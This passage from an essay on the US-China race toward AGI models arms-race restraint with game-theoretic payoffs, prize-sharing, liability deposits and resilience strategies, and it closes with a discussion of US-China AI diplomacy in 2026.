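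They also discuss putting advanced AI research under an international monopoly, as the American plans of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. Countries would then no longer compete to be first, but a monopoly faces the same political obstacles that defeated those plans. They think joint research on AI safety has a better chance. It requires less trust, since a country that learns to control its own system also makes its rival safer.

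### Punishment in a game that can end

Countries that expect to keep dealing with each other can enforce an agreement by threatening to end it. Abraham and colleagues study a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate. In their model, AGI can arrive in any round and end the game.

Let y be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, and c the shared danger. Let G be the expected gain from accelerating alone in that round, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B) in the earlier notation. In each round without AGI, a country also gains from ordinary progress in AI. It earns m if both countries hold back, n if both accelerate, and f if it accelerates alone. On average, (1 − y)/y rounds pass before AGI arrives.

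A country that keeps the agreement can expect

0.5(A + B) + m(1 − y)/y.

Suppose it cheats. With probability y, AGI arrives at once and it gets 0.5(A + B) + G − c. Otherwise it earns f, its rival starts accelerating too, and it can expect 0.5(A + B) − c + n(1 − y)/y from then on. Comparing the two totals, and cancelling what they share, shows that restraint holds if

c + (m − n)(1 − y)/y > yG + (1 − y)(f − n).

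The left side is what the cheater loses by replacing lasting restraint with a lasting race. The right side is what it gains before its rival responds. With G = 20, c = 10, m = 2, n = 1 and f = 4:

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round (y) | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29 | 3.9 | Yes |
| 25% | 13 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 50% | 11 | 11.5 | No |
| 90% | 10.1 | 18.3 | No |

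When AGI is far off, a state that cheats is unlikely to win before its rival responds, and it gives up many rounds of peaceful progress. Few rounds remain in which to punish cheating when AGI is close. As y approaches 1, the condition becomes c > G, which is the test for whether a single-round game is a stag hunt.

The threat also depends on quick detection. At y = 25 per cent, restraint holds if the rival notices the cheating after one or two rounds, but not after three, because the gain from cheating then rises to 16.8.

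Abraham and colleagues assume that mutual restraint can bring more in the meantime than mutual racing. But if racing produces better products and m is below n, a long wait makes the agreement harder to keep. With m = 1, n = 2 and y at 5 per cent, the left side is −9, so both countries would rather race.

They also keep y constant, though they accept that it may rise as research accumulates. Suppose both countries know that AGI will arrive in the next round. With c at 10, both will accelerate in that round whatever happens in this one, so neither can deter the other by threatening to accelerate, and the agreement fails this round. With c at 30, each is willing to hold back in the last round if the other does, so the threat to accelerate still works. Repeated dealings can sustain an agreement while AGI is distant, but when AGI is near, the agreement survives only if the shared danger is large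 enough to make restraint worthwhile in a single round.

### Sharing the prize

In Tan's model of deployment, a side may deploy at an expected loss because coming second would be worse. He proposes giving the second side a share S of the prize. The leader then gets (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower gets SπV − (1 − π)D. Leading is better than following when

V > I/((1 − 2S)π),

and the leader breaks even when

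V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

Setting the two thresholds equal gives the share that closes the gap between them:

S = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D).

With I = 1 and (1 − π)D = 4, the share is 4/9, or about 0.44. With π = 0.8 and D = 20, the thresholds change as follows:

| Share for second place (S) | Leading beats following if V is above | Leader breaks even if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
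| 0.2 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 10.4 |
| 0.44 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

Tan sets a different goal for his own share, S*. He wants neither side to deploy before the two sides together would break even. His formula is still the same, because at that share the leader and the follower each get 0, so their total is also 0.

A small share achieves little, as the table shows. A larger catastrophe also requires a larger share. If D is 100, S has to be 0.49, so the two sides would have to split the prize almost equally.

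Tan's example of such an arrangement is a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to distribute the profits from AGI. A company that broke this promise would have to answer to a court, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not. This is the commitment problem that Fearon found with rising powers. If both sides think the winner is only 50% likely to pay, a promised share of 0.44 is worth 0.22, and the threshold for racing falls from 11.25 to 2.25.

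Karl Mueller writes in the collection that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. By that reasoning, states should start sharing before anyone wins, for example by giving each other access to AI systems as they develop them. But sharing also helps a rival catch up, and Mueller warns that shared technology can make an attack easier.

### Making the leader pay

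Tan's other remedy is a liability L that the leader must pay if its system fails. The follower doesn't owe this money, so it doesn't cancel out when a side compares leading with following. If the second side gets no share of the prize, leading is better when

V > (I + (1 − π)L)/π.

Because both sides suffer the damage D, deployment breaks even for them jointly at V = (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. The threshold for racing equals this value when the liability L is 2D. With π = 0.8 and D = 20, a liability of 40 raises the threshold for racing from 1.25 to 11.25.

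The leader can still lose by deploying. At V = 11.25 it expects a payoff of −4, and it deploys only because it would also expect −4 as the follower. If the leader had to pay its rival instead of a regulator, a liability of D would be enough, and each side would expect 0.

Tan accepts that no company or state could put up 2D if D is the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive. A smaller liability would still help, since a liability of 5 would double the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5.

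Tan wants developers to deposit the penalty beforehand, because nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. They would lose the deposit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In his equation, however, the leader pays only if the system fails. A certain loss of 8 deters as much as a 20 per cent chance of losing 40, so the deposit could be a fifth as large under the certificate rule.

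A government could impose this rule on companies by law, but nobody could impose it on the United States or China. Each could agree to leave money with a neutral custodian, but as Tan notes, a leader might think dominating everyone else was worth losing the deposit.

### Making second place less dangerous

A state can reduce its loss from coming second without its rival's agreement, for example through the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller propose in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. They think the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

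The small model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates how much reducing the loss from coming second might help. With a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a prize worth 1 and a catastrophic loss of 9, a state whose loss from coming second equals the prize should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 37 per cent likely to build. Halving the loss from coming second would raise that limit to 44 per cent, and removing it would raise the limit to 54 per cent.

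Mutual restraint becomes possible when the chance of losing control reaches 10 per cent, and protecting only one side doesn't change that threshold. If both sides are resilient, the winner also has less to gain. Halving both the prize and the loss lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent. The United States would therefore benefit if China were also hard to dominate, much as Schelling thought it might be worth paying to improve a rival's warning system.

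Mueller's chapter in the collection also covers ways to reassure a rival. A state might share technology, be open about its projects, or deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable to attack. The last option conflicts with Rideout, since a state can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Most resilience measures, however, don't threaten anyone. Mueller adds that reputations change slowly, so a state that starts to hold back shouldn't expect its rival's trust immediately.

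### Would a faster race be safer?

The remedies discussed so far either slow the race or make it less tempting. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that it would be safer to go faster, as long as rivals can see each other's progress. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states can't tell how capable their rivals are or what they intend. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for such crises. She also hopes AGI would help governments predict how a crisis might escalate.

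She asks for only moderate openness, such as published test results and visible amounts of computing power. But she admits that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. She also accepts that governments could come to rely on AI forecasts that are wrong.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage regards speed as the problem. He notes that companies used to hold some models back for many months before release, whereas outside testing now often lasts only days or weeks. He attributes this change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition.

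The disagreement depends on the size of two risks: war while states wait for AGI, and loss of control if they hurry. Suppose uncertainty brings a 1 per cent risk of war each year. That adds up to about 14 per cent over 15 years, the short end of Kreps's estimate for the arrival of AGI, and about 5 per cent over five years. Cutting the wait from 15 years to five would then be safer only if it raised the chance of losing control by less than about 9 percentage points. If AGI is already close, as many researchers now think, hurrying would avoid less uncertainty, so there is less reason to do it.

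Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, and doesn't depend on it. Two countries could publish test results and count each other's chips while developing AI slowly. They would still face the risk, which Tan warns about, that good information near the end of a race may set off a final sprint.

### The United States and China in 2026

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue." The two governments plan another exchange by November.

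An incident channel can keep a state from mistaking a rival's accident for an attack or a bid for dominance, but it doesn't let either country check how fast the other is going. Talks could lead to inspections later, and even non-binding talk may help. It halved the rate of war in the experiment by Abbink and colleagues.

Trump has refused to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States would stay ahead of China. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had again rejected limits (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force," according to Gizmodo (*Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*).

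If Trump means what he says, he sees a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, and assurances from China would not change his mind. He might instead be bargaining. Either way, his statements give Chinese leaders a reason to expect the United States to race, and in a stag hunt that expectation can be enough to make them race too.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now. They find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the claim that China is racing almost entirely to American sources. If they are right, the United States may be racing against a rival that would have held back, as it did in the last months of the race against a German bomb. But Chinese leaders could be hiding a programme, and better verification would help settle the question.

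American policy has also been less consistent than Trump's statements. His government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under some conditions. A government determined to win above all else would probably not have done this. Mueller expects foreign governments to judge a country more by its actions than by its words, although he warns that they also tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.
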